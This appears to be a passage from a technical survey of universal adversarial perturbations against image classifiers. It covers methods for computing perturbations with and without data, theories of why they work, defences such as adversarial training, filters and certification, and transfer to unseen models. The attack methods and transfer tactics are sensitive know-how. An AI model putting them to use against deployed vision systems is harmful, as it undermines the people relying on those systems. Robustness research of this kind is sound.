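A method that needs no photos can be useful when the available photos differ from the classifier's training images. The Fast Feature Fool paper reports that the 2016 algorithm, given photos from Places-205, a collection of scenes, had a fooling rate of 28.2% on a GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet. This was half the rate that Fast Feature Fool achieved without photos.

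Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu later refined the approach as GD-UAP. Lee, Song and Son (2025), in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, give its loss as

L = −E_z Σᵢ log ‖Aᵢ(z + v)‖₂

Aᵢ is all the activations of layer i, and E_z is an average over random images z, such as noise. The pattern now has to cause strong activations when added to another image, as it will be in use. Published results for GD-UAP conflict. On VGG-16, Lee, Song and Son list a fooling rate of 90.0%, while the survey by Zhang and colleagues lists 63.1%. On GoogLeNet, Lee, Song and Son list the lower rate, 45.9% compared with 71.4% in the survey. Different variants of the method could explain this, so a single quoted figure for GD-UAP is not a reliable baseline.

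### Artificial training images

Another solution keeps an ordinary loss but replaces the photos with synthetic images. The survey describes a method that starts from noise and adjusts it until the network confidently assigns it to a class. These "class impressions" serve as the training images. Patterns computed this way average 73.9% on the five networks in the table above.

Jigsaw images, which are artificial patchwork patterns that imitate some statistics of photos, work better. The method using them minimizes the cosine similarity between the network's outputs with and without the pattern, so it needs no labels. Its fooling rate averages 84.1% across networks with jigsaw images and 94.2% with ImageNet photos. About half of the difference comes from ResNet-152, where the rate is 65.4% with jigsaw images and 90.2% with photos.

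Unrelated photos can also be used. Another method in the survey averages 92.9% with ImageNet photos and 86.1% with photos from COCO, another public collection. It still reaches 76.8% on GoogLeNet, so the 2016 algorithm's sharp drop with Places photos was partly due to a weakness in that algorithm.

Lee, Song and Son's own method, PSP-UAP, takes its training images from the unfinished pattern. They noticed that a network assigns different labels to different regions of a universal pattern. In each round, the software adds noise to the current pattern, cuts out ten random regions and enlarges them to full size. It then rotates, rescales or shuffles these samples and updates the pattern to maximize the network's activations on them. The average fooling rate on the five networks is 90.0%, against 88.0% for the best earlier data-free method in their comparison.

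PSP-UAP is also meant to give more weight to samples that the pattern barely affects. But the published formula puts this weight inside a logarithm, where a constant factor has no effect on the gradient, so it is worth checking the released code before rebuilding the method. Lee, Song and Son also tuned the settings on ImageNet training images, so this method is not free of real data either.

### Singular vectors of a layer

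Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, need only a handful of photos to compute a universal perturbation. They look for the pattern that most changes the output of a single layer, and rely on that change spreading through the later layers to alter the predicted label.

For a small pattern v, the change in the output of a layer f is roughly linear:

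f(x + v) − f(x) ≈ J(x) · v

J(x) is the layer's Jacobian, a table of slopes that shows how much each output of the layer changes with each pixel value. The best pattern for a batch of images is then the solution of

maximize Σⱼ ‖J(xⱼ) · v‖_q^q, subject to ‖v‖∞ = 10

The exponent q determines how much the largest changes count. With q = 2 and a limit on the pattern's ℓ₂ length instead, the solution would be the ordinary leading singular vector of the stacked Jacobians, the direction they stretch most.

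The software finds v iteratively. In each round, it multiplies the current pattern by the stacked Jacobians, raises the absolute value of each entry to the power q − 1 while keeping its sign, multiplies the result by the transposed Jacobians and keeps only the signs. After a few dozen rounds, it scales the pattern to the budget. Standard deep-learning software can compute these products without storing the Jacobians, which would take up about 30 terabytes for 64 images and one early layer of VGG-19.

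With 64 images and q = 10, the best fooling rates were 52% on VGG-16, 60% on VGG-19 and 44% on ResNet-50. Setting q to about 5 raised the VGG-19 rate to roughly 63%, and 16 images were enough for 56%. The choice of layer matters more than the number of images. The rate ranged from 33% to 60% across the VGG-19 layers listed and was generally higher for layers near the input.

These rates were impressive in 2017, when the 2016 algorithm reached only about 20% with 128 images in the same laboratory. They are now low for a white-box method, but the computation takes about a minute and needs no labels.

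### Procedural noise

Unlike the methods so far, procedural noise does not require gradients. The term comes from computer graphics, where a short formula generates a texture from a few adjustable numbers, such as the width and direction of stripes. *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) applies such textures to networks whose inner workings are hidden. An attacker can try different settings of the formula, query the model with each texture and keep the one that changes the most labels. With queries alone, searching over a few numbers is feasible and much easier than searching over 150,528 separate pixel values. However, the attacker can find only patterns that the formula can produce.

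### Networks that output patterns

Instead of adjusting the pattern's values directly, Poursaeed and colleagues train a second network, a generator G, to produce them. They draw one random image Z, keep it fixed and scale the generator's output to the budget:

v = G(Z) · min(1, ξ / ‖G(Z)‖ₚ)

Generator-based methods add the perturbation v to photos, run the classifier on them and use the gradient of the loss to update the generator's weights. Once training ends, only v is needed.

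Under the ℓ₂ budget of 2,000, this raised the fooling rate on VGG-19 from the original 84.5% to 94.9%, but lowered it on ResNet-152 from 88.5% to 79.5%. Under the ℓ∞ budget of 10, the rates were 83.7% on VGG-16, 80.1% on VGG-19 and 82.7% on Inception-V3. Several later papers, including the survey, list the Inception-V3 figure under GoogLeNet, a different network.

The extra network no longer seems worthwhile for a single pattern, since plain mini-batch ascent did better in the 2025 comparison with both 10,000 and 500 images. A generator makes more sense for producing many patterns. *NAG* (2017) trains a generator with an added loss that rewards differences between its patterns. In one example, four patterns from the same generator made GoogLeNet give the same photo four different wrong labels.

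### How the methods compare

The table gives white-box fooling rates on VGG-16, for which most papers report a result. Every row uses an ℓ∞ budget of 10 and ImageNet validation images. All these methods need the model's weights, and the third column shows which part of the model each one works on. The rows from before 2025 are mainly of historical interest.

| Method and year | Images used to compute the pattern | Part of the model | Fooling rate |
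|---|---|---|---|
| Original algorithm, 2016 | 10,000 photos | label scores | 78.3% |
| Fast Feature Fool, 2017 | none (1,000 photos for selection) | many layers | 47.1% |
| Singular vectors, 2017 | 64 photos | one layer | 52% |
| Generator network, 2017 | ImageNet photos | label probabilities | 83.7% |
| GD-UAP, 2018 | none | many layers | 63.1% or 90.0% |
| CD-UAP with all classes attacked, 2020 | ImageNet photos | label scores | 93.7% |
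| Jigsaw images, 2021 | artificial images | network output | 89.5% |
| Mini-batch ascent, 2018 method run in 2025 | 10,000 / 500 photos | label probabilities | 92.8% / 73.1% |
| DM-UAP, 2025 | 10,000 / 500 photos | label probabilities and weights | 98.4% / 96.8% |
| PSP-UAP, 2025 | none (photos for tuning) | many layers | 96.3% |

The data-free methods look better on VGG-16 than on other networks. On GoogLeNet, PSP-UAP reaches 81.4%, while DM-UAP, which uses 10,000 photos, reaches 93.3%. On Inception-V3, PSP-UAP reaches only 65.4%. All the networks attacked in these comparisons are convolutional, and most date from 2012 to 2016, so a rate near 100% on them is weak evidence about newer architectures.

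Mini-batch ascent with a capped loss is a sensible start for someone with the model's weights and several thousand photos, because it takes little code and its results are close to the best. DM-UAP is worth its longer running time when there are only a few hundred photos. If there are no photos of the right kind, it makes sense to make one pattern from an unrelated photo collection and another with PSP-UAP, then compare the two on whatever real images are available.

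## Why one pattern works on many images, and whether retraining removes the weakness

A classifier divides a space of 150,528 dimensions into regions, and it is not obvious why a step in one fixed direction should lead out of most of them. Researchers have proposed two explanations. One is that the decision boundaries near very different images seem to share the same weak directions. The other is that the pattern may contain features that affect the network more than those of the photo. Retraining a network on perturbed images helps to test both, because it shows how much the weakness shrinks and how much accuracy the network loses.

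### What the boundaries have in common

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared their universal pattern for CaffeNet with random patterns of the same ℓ₂ length. At a length of 2,000, the universal pattern changed 85% of labels, while a random one changed only 10%.

A random pattern's typical component along any one direction is its length divided by √d, where d is the number of pixel values. To reach a boundary at distance ‖r‖, a random pattern must therefore be about √d · ‖r‖ long, which is roughly 20,000 for most ImageNet images. The universal pattern is a tenth as long. If the boundaries near different images faced in unrelated directions, even the best universal pattern would have to be about as long as a random one, so the boundaries must share some directions.

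To find these directions, the researchers computed the smallest push r(x) for many images. Each push is perpendicular to the boundary it reaches, so it points along the boundary's normal. They scaled the normals to length 1, made them the columns of a matrix and calculated its singular values, which show how much of the normals' variation lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The singular values fell quickly, while those of a matrix of random directions fell slowly. Most normals therefore lie close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the image space.

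The researchers then drew a random pattern of length 2,000 from the first 100 of these directions and added it to new images. It fooled the network on nearly 38% of them.

A rough calculation shows why the smaller subspace helps. A required length of 20,000 corresponds to a boundary about 50 away. A random pattern of length 2,000 typically moves an image only 2,000/388, or about 5, along the normal. If the pattern and the normal both lie in the same 100 dimensions, it typically moves the image 2,000/√100, or 200, which is more than enough to cross the boundary when the movement is toward it. Half the time the movement is away from it, so if each image had just one flat boundary, a random pattern from the subspace would fool at most half of the images on average.

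The shared normals can explain the rise from 10% to 38%, but not the further rise to 85%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute the difference to their algorithm, which looks for an especially good direction in the subspace instead of taking a random one.

### The curvature theory

No single pattern can move images across a flat boundary from both sides, as in the worked example with two opposite boundaries. If a flat surface separates two labels, with half of the images on each side, a pattern v can fool the classifier on at most one half. Fooling it on the other half requires the opposite pattern, −v.

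Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues first worked out how much flat boundaries can explain in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (2017, later presented at ICLR 2018). If all the normals to the boundaries lie in a subspace of m dimensions and every image is at distance 1 from its boundary, then there is a pattern v of length at most √(e·m)/δ (e ≈ 2.718) such that adding either v or −v changes the label of at least a fraction 1 − δ of the images. With m = 100 and δ = 0.1, this limit is about 165 times the distance to the boundary. The pattern for CaffeNet was only about 40 times that distance, and it worked without switching to −v for some images. They concluded that flat boundaries could not fully account for the weakness of deep networks.

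Their second model uses curvature. A boundary is positively curved along a direction if it bends around the image. Suppose that, in a two-dimensional slice, the region with the image's label is a disk of radius 10 and the image is 1 from the edge. A step at right angles to the shortest push, in either direction, leaves the disk after √(10² − 9²), or about 4.4. If the boundary were flat, such a step would never change the label. A direction along which the boundary bends around most images can therefore change the label of most images, wherever their normals point.

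The theorem requires a subspace S of m dimensions in which most directions have this property for almost every image. For an image x, let z = x + r(x) be the nearest boundary point and F the rival label's score minus the current label's score. The condition is

P( uᵀHu ≥ κ · α · ‖u‖² for every u ) ≥ 1 − β

The probability is over random directions v in S. H is the Hessian of F at z, a table of second derivatives, restricted to the plane that contains r(x) and v, and u is any vector in that plane. The factor α = ‖∇F(z)‖ / ‖r(x)‖ corrects for the steepness of F. The number κ is the minimum curvature, and β is the largest share of directions in S that may fail the condition. The theorem also assumes that this quadratic description of the boundary holds far enough from the image. There is then a pattern v that changes the label on at least 1 − δ − β of images, with

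‖v‖₂ ≤ √(2 · ln(2/δ) / m) / κ + 1/√κ

Lengths are again in units of the distance to the boundary. With κ = 0.1, m = 100 and δ = 0.1, the limit is 2.4 + 3.2 ≈ 5.6, and stronger curvature lowers it.

The theorem also suggests making patterns by drawing random vectors from S, since most of them should work. The researchers tested this on LeNet, a small network trained on CIFAR-10. They averaged the Hessians for 100 training images and kept the most positively curved directions. Random patterns from a few of these directions fooled the network on nearly 85% of validation images, at a fifth of the length that ordinary random noise would need. The 2016 algorithm did about as well but needed at least 2,000 images. Patterns drawn from the subspace of normals did worse.

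This is good evidence that curvature matters, but the theorem assumes a minimum curvature in every direction of the slice, and the researchers measured an average that leaves out the direction of the shortest push. The 85% also comes from a small network with ten labels. For CaffeNet on ImageNet, the researchers showed slices in which the boundary bends strongly around the image along the universal pattern and is nearly flat along random directions.

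### A pattern with features of its own

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) argue in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* that a universal pattern contains features that a network recognizes on their own, and that the photo underneath acts like background noise. Their explanation doesn't rely on decision boundaries.

Their test uses logits, the scores a network computes for each label before converting them into probabilities. They run the network three times, on an image a, on a pattern b and on the sum c = a + b. Each run gives a list of 1,000 logits. They then calculate the Pearson correlation between the lists:

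PCC(Lₐ, L_c) = cov(Lₐ, L_c) / (σₐ · σ_c)

Here cov is the covariance and σ the standard deviation of each list. A value near 1 means the logits of the sum rise and fall with those of the image, and a value near 0 means they are unrelated. The same calculation for b shows how closely the logits of the sum follow those of the pattern.

To check the measure, the researchers added together the two photos in each of 1,000 random ImageNet pairs and ran the sums through VGG-19. In 445 cases, the network gave the sum the label of one of the two photos. In 96% of those cases, it was the label of the photo with the higher correlation.

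Ordinary noise leaves an image's logits mostly intact. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the correlation between the logits of the clean and noisy images was still 0.91. When a universal pattern targeted at "sea lion" was added to an image, the logits of the result followed those of the pattern, and their correlation with the original image's logits was close to zero. An untargeted universal pattern also dominated the image, but less strongly.

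With per-image perturbations, by contrast, the logits of the perturbed image still resembled those of the original image more than those of the perturbation, yet the network gave the wrong label. Such a perturbation forms the features of another class only in combination with the image it was made for, which would explain why it usually fails on other images.

If photos act only as noise, it should matter little which photos are used to compute a pattern. The researchers made targeted patterns for eight labels using ImageNet and three unrelated photo collections. On GoogLeNet, the average share of images that received the target label was between 58.9% and 60.0% for all four collections. (The previous section reported a larger gap between ImageNet and COCO photos, but that comparison was less even because the ImageNet pattern was untargeted and the COCO patterns were targeted.) Plain white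 images and Gaussian noise gave worse results, so the images used to compute a pattern do seem to need to resemble photos.

The published correlation plots mainly use one image and one target label, with further examples in a supplement. The account describes how the logits behave once a strong pattern exists, but does not explain why such a faint pattern can influence them more than the photo does.

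### Dominant labels and the directions of classes

The wrong labels that universal patterns produce may help explain why one pattern works on many images. For GoogLeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew an arrow from label i to label j whenever a universal pattern made the network classify most images of class i as j. The graph had separate groups of labels, and most arrows in each group led to a single label. The algorithm was not designed to target these dominant labels. The researchers suggested that such labels occupy large regions of image space, but did not test this.

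Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, build on the curvature theory with a more specific explanation. They found the directions along which the boundary between one class and all the others curves most. A step along a positively curved direction pushed images into that class, and a step along a negatively curved one pushed them out. Steps along flat directions had almost no effect. In one example, faint diamond-shaped stripes made a network classify a deer as a frog, and the same stripes worked on most other images.

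The frog score changed in nearly the same way whatever the starting image. Jetley and colleagues describe this as approximate additivity, meaning that a class score is roughly one function of the image's component along the direction plus another function of everything else. A fixed pattern therefore contributes similarly to the score on every photo.

The networks also depend on these directions for ordinary classification. When the researchers reduced the images to their components along relatively few of the most curved directions, the networks often kept much of their accuracy. The flattest directions were far less useful. Per-image and universal perturbations both had large components along the directions that accuracy depended on.

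This suggests that a defence cannot simply discard the vulnerable directions. Jetley and colleagues tried a crude way of doing so on AlexNet, shrinking images from 227 pixels a side to 100 and enlarging them again. Accuracy fell from 57.8% to 48.1%. Per-image perturbations that had changed every label on the original network now changed only 41.7%. Making these perturbations ten times longer raised this to 88.3%, although their length was still only about 1.5% of that of the images.

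### Where the accounts disagree

In both accounts, the important directions are properties of the network, not of a particular photo. The curvature theory attributes a pattern's universality to the shape of the boundary around the images, while Zhang and colleagues attribute it to the pattern's own features. Their method for computing patterns does not depend on curvature.

Work by Jetley and colleagues suggests that the explanation based on boundary shape and the one based on features largely describe the same thing. If the boundary of the frog class bends in the same way around most images, adding the corresponding stripes raises the frog score on most images. A network that responds this way treats the stripes as a feature of frogs. Dominant labels are also consistent with this, since a pattern built from the features of one class should move many images to that class.

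Explanations still differ on what happens to the photo. Zhang and colleagues say that a universal pattern corrupts the photo's features until the network cannot recognize them. Under additivity, the photo's contribution would remain, but the pattern's would outweigh it. A correlation near zero does not show which explanation is right, because a large enough contribution from the pattern could produce it in either case.

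### Fine-tuning on a fixed set of patterns

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried to remove the weakness from VGG-F by training it further on perturbed images with their correct labels. They computed ten universal patterns and trained the network for five more passes through the training data, adding one of the ten to about half of the images. For each of these images, they scaled the pattern to the smallest size that fooled the network, since this led to less overfitting than adding it at full size.

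A new pattern computed against the retrained network, with the usual cap of 10, had a fooling rate of 76.2%, down from 93.7% before retraining. A second round of retraining, using ten patterns computed against the new network, gave 80.0%, and further rounds did not bring the rate below 76.2%. The retrained network also made slightly more errors on clean images.

The test must include a new pattern computed for the retrained network, because the original ten were computed from the old weights. If those ten stop working, the network may have learned to resist only them, and an attacker with access to the retrained network would compute a new one.

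The curvature theory predicts this failure. If random vectors from a whole subspace work, there are many nearly perpendicular patterns, and a network that resists ten of them can still be fooled by the rest. Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, suggest instead that the network overfits to patterns that stay fixed during training. Both explanations may be true, but the second is more hopeful because it implies that retraining should work much better if the patterns keep changing along with the network.

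### Updating the pattern during training

*Universal Adversarial Training* does this by training the weights and the pattern against each other:

minimize over w, maximize over ‖v‖ₚ ≤ ε: (1/N) · Σᵢ ℓ(w, xᵢ + v, yᵢ)

Here w is the network's weights, and ε is the budget. For each batch of images, the algorithm updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. It then updates the pattern with one sign step of the mini-batch ascent described earlier, with step size ε. The pattern carries over from batch to batch, so the algorithm doesn't have to start from scratch each time. Training takes about twice as long as usual.

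The table gives accuracies for a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8. For the last column, the researchers computed new patterns for each trained network. "Per-image" means training on a separate perturbation for every image.

| Training | Clean images | With a new universal pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 9.2% |
| Per-image, one gradient step | 91.4% | 51.0% |
| Per-image, PGD | 87.3% | 86.1% |
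| Universal, sign steps | 93.5% | 91.8% |
| Universal, Adam | 94.3% | 91.6% |

Universal training with sign steps removes nearly all of the damage at this perturbation size and lowers clean accuracy by 1.7 points. Per-image training with PGD also works, because a network that withstands the worst perturbation for each image must withstand a shared one of the same size. But per-image training lowers clean accuracy by about 8 points and takes considerably longer.

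Universal training reduces clean accuracy more on ImageNet. With a budget of 10, it lowered AlexNet's clean accuracy from 56.4% to 49.5%, but raised its accuracy under a new pattern from 3.9% to 42.0%. A faster variant updates the weights and the pattern from the same gradient computation, which adds almost no training time. AlexNet trained this way reached 48.4% on clean images but only 28.3% under attack.

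A network that resists universal patterns can still be fooled by patterns computed for each image. Under a 20-step PGD attack on each image, the CIFAR-10 network trained with sign steps had 17.2% accuracy, and the one trained with Adam had only 2.6%.

### Sharing perturbations within a batch

Mummadi and colleagues take a middle course between per-image and universal training. They split each batch into groups of s images and compute one perturbation per group with PGD and a capped loss. They then train on the perturbed images. With s = 1, this is ordinary per-image adversarial training. As s grows, the attack in training becomes weaker and more like a universal one:

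per-image risk = R₁ ≥ R₂ ≥ R₄ ≥ … ≥ universal risk

Rₛ is the expected loss when each group of s images shares a single worst-case perturbation. Training to reduce Rₛ also limits the universal risk. A larger s wastes less of the network's capacity on resisting perturbations that work on only a few images.

The researchers measured robustness as the smallest ℓ∞ budget at which they could find a universal pattern that caused errors on 75% of images. A higher figure means a more robust model, but a stronger search might find a pattern that works at a smaller budget. They used groups of 64 for CIFAR-10 and groups of 32 for a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

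| Data and training | Clean accuracy | Budget needed |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 93.3% | 14.9 |
| CIFAR-10, shared, no loss of accuracy | about 93% | 22.7 |
| CIFAR-10, shared, some loss accepted | 90% | 44.1 |
| ImageNet subset, ordinary | 77.6% | 8.4 |
| ImageNet subset, shared, no loss of accuracy | about 78% | 15.0 |
| ImageNet subset, shared, some loss accepted | 72.7% | 25.6 |

To match the clean accuracy of shared training on CIFAR-10, ordinary adversarial training needed a perturbation budget about 5 lower. Both did better than the 2016 fine-tuning method, which also took about 16 times as long per pass. The conclusion held when the researchers attacked the networks with the 2016 algorithm instead of their own.

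The weakness remains in all of these cases, but universal patterns have to be larger to fool the hardened networks, and at a budget of about 25 they are clearly visible. Visibility matters most to an attacker who needs to stay unnoticed.

A further experiment supports the feature account. Mummadi and colleagues attacked a network that labels every pixel of a street photo, trying to make it output the labels of one particular other scene. Compared with ordinary adversarial training, shared training raised the budget needed for a universal pattern from 62.5 to 111.7, but lowered that for a per-image perturbation from 11 to 5.9. They explain that a per-image perturbation can weaken edges already in the photo as well as add new shapes. A universal pattern cannot erase the details of unknown photos, so it has to add strong shapes from the target scene. Shared training mainly makes the network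 more resistant to added shapes.

These results show that retraining can achieve more than a small gain, contrary to the pessimistic reading of the 2016 experiment. They only partly support the claim of Jetley and colleagues that robustness must reduce accuracy. AlexNet did lose 7 points of accuracy, but networks on CIFAR-10 became much more robust with little or no loss. Jetley and colleagues studied the effect of suppressing a network's existing features, whereas retraining can also lead the network to use different ones.

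### Filters in front of the network

Retraining is not always possible, for example when the network is already in use. Akhtar, Liu and Mian (2017), in *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, leave the classifier unchanged and put a second network, the Perturbation Rectifying Network, in front of it. They train this second network on clean and perturbed images so that the classifier gives each image it outputs the same label as the clean original. Computing hundreds of universal patterns would take too long, so they make extra ones by taking random steps along the directions of those they already have.

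A separate detector takes the difference between the filter's input and output, converts it into frequencies and checks whether it looks like a universal pattern. If it does, the classifier receives the filtered image. Otherwise, it receives the original. Akhtar and colleagues report a success rate of up to 97.5% on new images with new patterns.

Mopuri and colleagues tested the filter and some simpler defences on GoogLeNet. Two of the simpler defences, JPEG compression and bilateral smoothing (which blurs fine texture but keeps edges), need no training. The tests used one pattern from the 2016 algorithm, the kind Akhtar and colleagues had trained the filter on, and one that Mopuri's team computed from real photos with their own method, GD-UAP.

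| Defence | Accuracy on clean images | Fooling rate, 2016 pattern | Fooling rate, GD-UAP pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7% | 78.5% | 83.5% |
| Rectifying network | 68.9% | 21.4% | 52.5% |
| JPEG at quality 75 | 67.5% | 42.6% | 61.4% |
| Bilateral smoothing | 60.3% | 22.7% | 22.3% |

The rectifying network lowers clean accuracy by less than one point and works well against the familiar kind of pattern, but the unfamiliar kind still has a fooling rate above 50%. Smoothing works about equally well against both kinds, but it lowers clean accuracy by more than 9 points.

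Even 52.5% may understate the problem, because this attack doesn't use the filter's weights. The filter and classifier form one larger network with ordinary gradients, so an attacker who has both can compute a pattern that gets through the filter. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and recommend keeping the filter secret. They add that their detector catches stronger patterns more easily. A proper white-box test would compute a new pattern against the filter, detector and classifier together.

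### Guarantees against every pattern

Even testing with a new pattern covers only one attack, and a better algorithm might find a stronger pattern. Certification is an attempt to prove that no pattern within the budget can do more than a certain amount of damage.

Interval bound propagation, a common technique, replaces each pixel value x with the range from x − ε to x + ε and calculates the range of values that each layer could then produce. If the correct label's lowest score is above every other label's highest score, no perturbation of at most ε per pixel can change the predicted label. The ranges grow from layer to layer and include combinations of values that cannot occur, so the method often fails to prove robustness that exists. Networks usually need special training to give useful bounds.

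Xu and Singh (2024), in *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*, present CITRUS, the first certified training method for universal patterns. It relies on the fact that a universal pattern must fool the network on more than one image. For each image xᵢ in a batch, CITRUS computes a perturbation vᵢ that fools the network on that image. It then adds each of the other images' perturbations to xᵢ separately, puts a small box of possible values around each result and trains the network to classify everything in the boxes correctly.

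The method leaves out the image's own perturbation. In a test on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, including it lowered clean accuracy from 63.1% to 50.2% and raised certified accuracy only from 39.9% to 40.1%.

The boxes cover only part of the permitted range, so the guarantee comes from a separate program that checks the finished network. It takes five test images at a time and calculates a lower bound on the accuracy when any single permitted pattern is added to all five. Xu and Singh average these bounds over the test set. One pattern used on the whole test set cannot do more damage than the worst pattern for each group of five, so the average is also a valid lower bound for universal patterns.

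These are the results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. SABR is an earlier certified method designed for per-image perturbations.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Per-image adversarial, PGD | 87.3% | 0.0% |
| Universal adversarial | 94.3% | 0.9% |
| SABR | 52.4% | 41.6% |
| CITRUS | 63.1% | 39.9% |

CITRUS has almost the same certified accuracy as SABR. On clean images, it is about 11 points more accurate than SABR but 31 points less accurate than universal adversarial training.

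The certified figure of 0.9% is only a lower bound, so it does not show that universal adversarial training fails. In the earlier test, networks trained this way kept an accuracy of over 91% under the strongest pattern the researchers found. Their true worst-case accuracy lies somewhere between the two figures, and neither method can determine where. For CITRUS, the worst-case accuracy is at least 39.9%. With a smaller perturbation budget, a guarantee sacrifices less accuracy on clean images. At 2/255, CITRUS reaches 83.5% on clean images and a certified accuracy of 67.0%.

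## Making a pattern work on models it was not computed on

Most of the fooling rates so far come from white-box tests. In practice, whoever computes a pattern rarely has access to the model it will be used on, so they have to compute it on a surrogate and hope that it transfers. It often does, but the fooling rate can fall by a few points or drop to almost nothing, depending largely on how different the two models are.

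### The 2016 table

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested each of their six patterns, with an ℓ∞ budget of 10, on all six networks. Each row gives the fooling rates of one pattern in percent, with the white-box rate in italics. The last column is the average over the other five networks.

| Computed on | VGG-F | CaffeNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | Other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
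| VGG-F | *93.7* | 71.8 | 48.4 | 42.1 | 42.1 | 47.4 | 50.4 |
| CaffeNet | 74.0 | *93.3* | 47.7 | 39.9 | 39.9 | 48.0 | 49.9 |
| GoogLeNet | 46.2 | 43.8 | *78.9* | 39.2 | 39.8 | 45.5 | 42.9 |
| VGG-16 | 63.4 | 55.8 | 56.5 | *78.3* | 73.1 | 63.4 | 62.4 |
| VGG-19 | 64.0 | 57.2 | 53.6 | 73.5 | *77.8* | 58.0 | 61.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 46.3 | 46.3 | 50.5 | 47.0 | 45.5 | *84.0* | 47.1 |

Every transfer rate is at least 39%, well above the 8% to 13% that random noise achieves. The choice of surrogate makes a large difference, and a high white-box rate is no reason to pick one. The patterns for VGG-16 and GoogLeNet are about equally strong on their own networks, but the VGG-16 pattern has an average fooling rate of 62% on the other five networks, while the GoogLeNet pattern averages only 43%.

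Transfer is also not symmetric. The VGG-16 pattern fools GoogLeNet on 56.5% of images, while the GoogLeNet pattern fools VGG-16 on 39.2%. Similarity between the two networks cannot explain this difference, because the similarity is the same in both directions.

GoogLeNet was the better surrogate when Liu and colleagues reran the 2016 algorithm. Its pattern had an average fooling rate of 45.7% on four other networks, compared with 40.1% for the VGG-16 pattern. The asymmetry between the two networks also reversed, with the VGG-16 pattern fooling GoogLeNet on 33.5% of images and the GoogLeNet pattern fooling VGG-16 on 52.9%. The two groups used different sets of test networks and may have used different copies of the networks' weights. Comparing candidate surrogates directly is therefore safer than relying on a published ranking.

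### Why VGG-16 and VGG-19 count almost as one model

The VGG-16 pattern loses only 5 points when applied to VGG-19, which has the same design but three more convolutional layers. In *Transferable Universal Adversarial Perturbations Using Generative Models*, Hashemi, Bär and colleagues (2020) used SSIM to compare the average responses of VGG-16's early layers with those of other networks. The similarity to VGG-19 fell from 0.94 in the first layer to 0.60 in the sixth, while the similarity to ResNet-152 fell from 0.57 to 0.01.

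VGG-F and CaffeNet are another such pair, as both closely resemble AlexNet. VGG-F has little in common with VGG-16 despite the similar name, and its pattern fools VGG-16 on only 42% of images.

The survey by Zhang and colleagues lists eight methods that use VGG-19 as the surrogate, and gives the rule of thumb that a higher white-box rate goes with better transfer. The rule holds on VGG-16, where the eight methods rank in the same order as on VGG-19. It does not hold on ResNet-152: the two methods with the highest white-box rates, 94.0% and 92.5%, reach only 36.4% and 35.4%, while the 2016 algorithm, with a white-box rate of 77.8%, reaches 58.0%.

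Part of this contrast probably arises because the survey takes its figures from different papers. When Liu and colleagues re-ran the 2016 algorithm, the pattern it computed on VGG-19 fooled ResNet-152 on only 28.5% of images. Still, success on VGG-16 clearly did not predict success on ResNet-152.

Targeted patterns transfer less well. According to the survey, they rarely produce the chosen label on another network, though they do so more often when both networks belong to the same family.

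### Several surrogates at once

A pattern computed on one network can exploit quirks that no other network has. If the same pattern has to fool several networks, it should rely more on weaknesses they share. The usual method is to average the loss over all the surrogate networks and compute the pattern as before.

An early paper, *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models* (2017), describes a generator trained against three CIFAR-10 networks at once. Its patterns fooled each of the three about as well as patterns made for a single network. This shows that one pattern can fool several models used in training, but not whether it would also fool models that weren't.

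Liu and colleagues tested patterns on models they were not computed on. They used mini-batch ascent to compute one pattern on AlexNet and VGG-16 together. The table compares it with patterns computed on each network alone.

| Computed on | GoogLeNet | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 42.8% | 54.0% | 30.5% |
| VGG-16 | 45.0% | 84.9% | 44.8% |
| Both | 63.5% | 86.5% | 48.4% |

The second surrogate adds 18 points on GoogLeNet but only 2 to 4 on the other two networks. A pattern computed on GoogLeNet alone fools ResNet-152 on 51.7% of images, more than the pair does, so the choice of surrogate can matter more than the number of surrogates.

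The published average for the pair is 74.1%, but it includes AlexNet and VGG-16. The average on the four networks not used to compute the pattern is 64.2%.

### Aggregated gradients

Liu and colleagues also changed how the pattern is updated. Mini-batch ascent uses only the sign of each gradient value, so a tiny value moves a pixel as far as a large one. Their example has four pixel values and two successive batches of images.

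| | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Value 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient from batch 1 | −0.01 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Gradient from batch 2 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.30 | −0.01 |
| Result of two sign steps | 0 | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| One sign step on the sum | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

Taking two separate steps loses the strong gradients for values 1 and 4, because an opposing gradient of 0.01 cancels each of them. Adding the gradients before taking the sign preserves them.

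The method takes a batch of 250 images and makes a temporary copy of the pattern. It updates the copy on many small batches of 1 to 10 images and adds up the gradients. It then discards the copy and updates the real pattern with a single step, using only the sign of the summed gradients.

Larger batches also make the gradients steadier, but very large batches produced weaker patterns. Liu and colleagues suggest that these patterns settle on a sharp peak of the loss, where a small change in the images or the network makes them much less effective. The noise in small batches would help the pattern leave such a peak. This idea comes from research on training networks, and their results are consistent with it but don't test it directly.

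Over all 20 pairs of different networks in the comparison, the average transfer rate rose from 56.1% with plain ascent to 62.0%. Adding momentum, which carries part of the earlier steps into each new one, raised it to 63.9%. Keeping the temporary copy instead of summing its gradients produced a weaker pattern, so the gain does not come just from computing more gradients.

### Losses on the first layer

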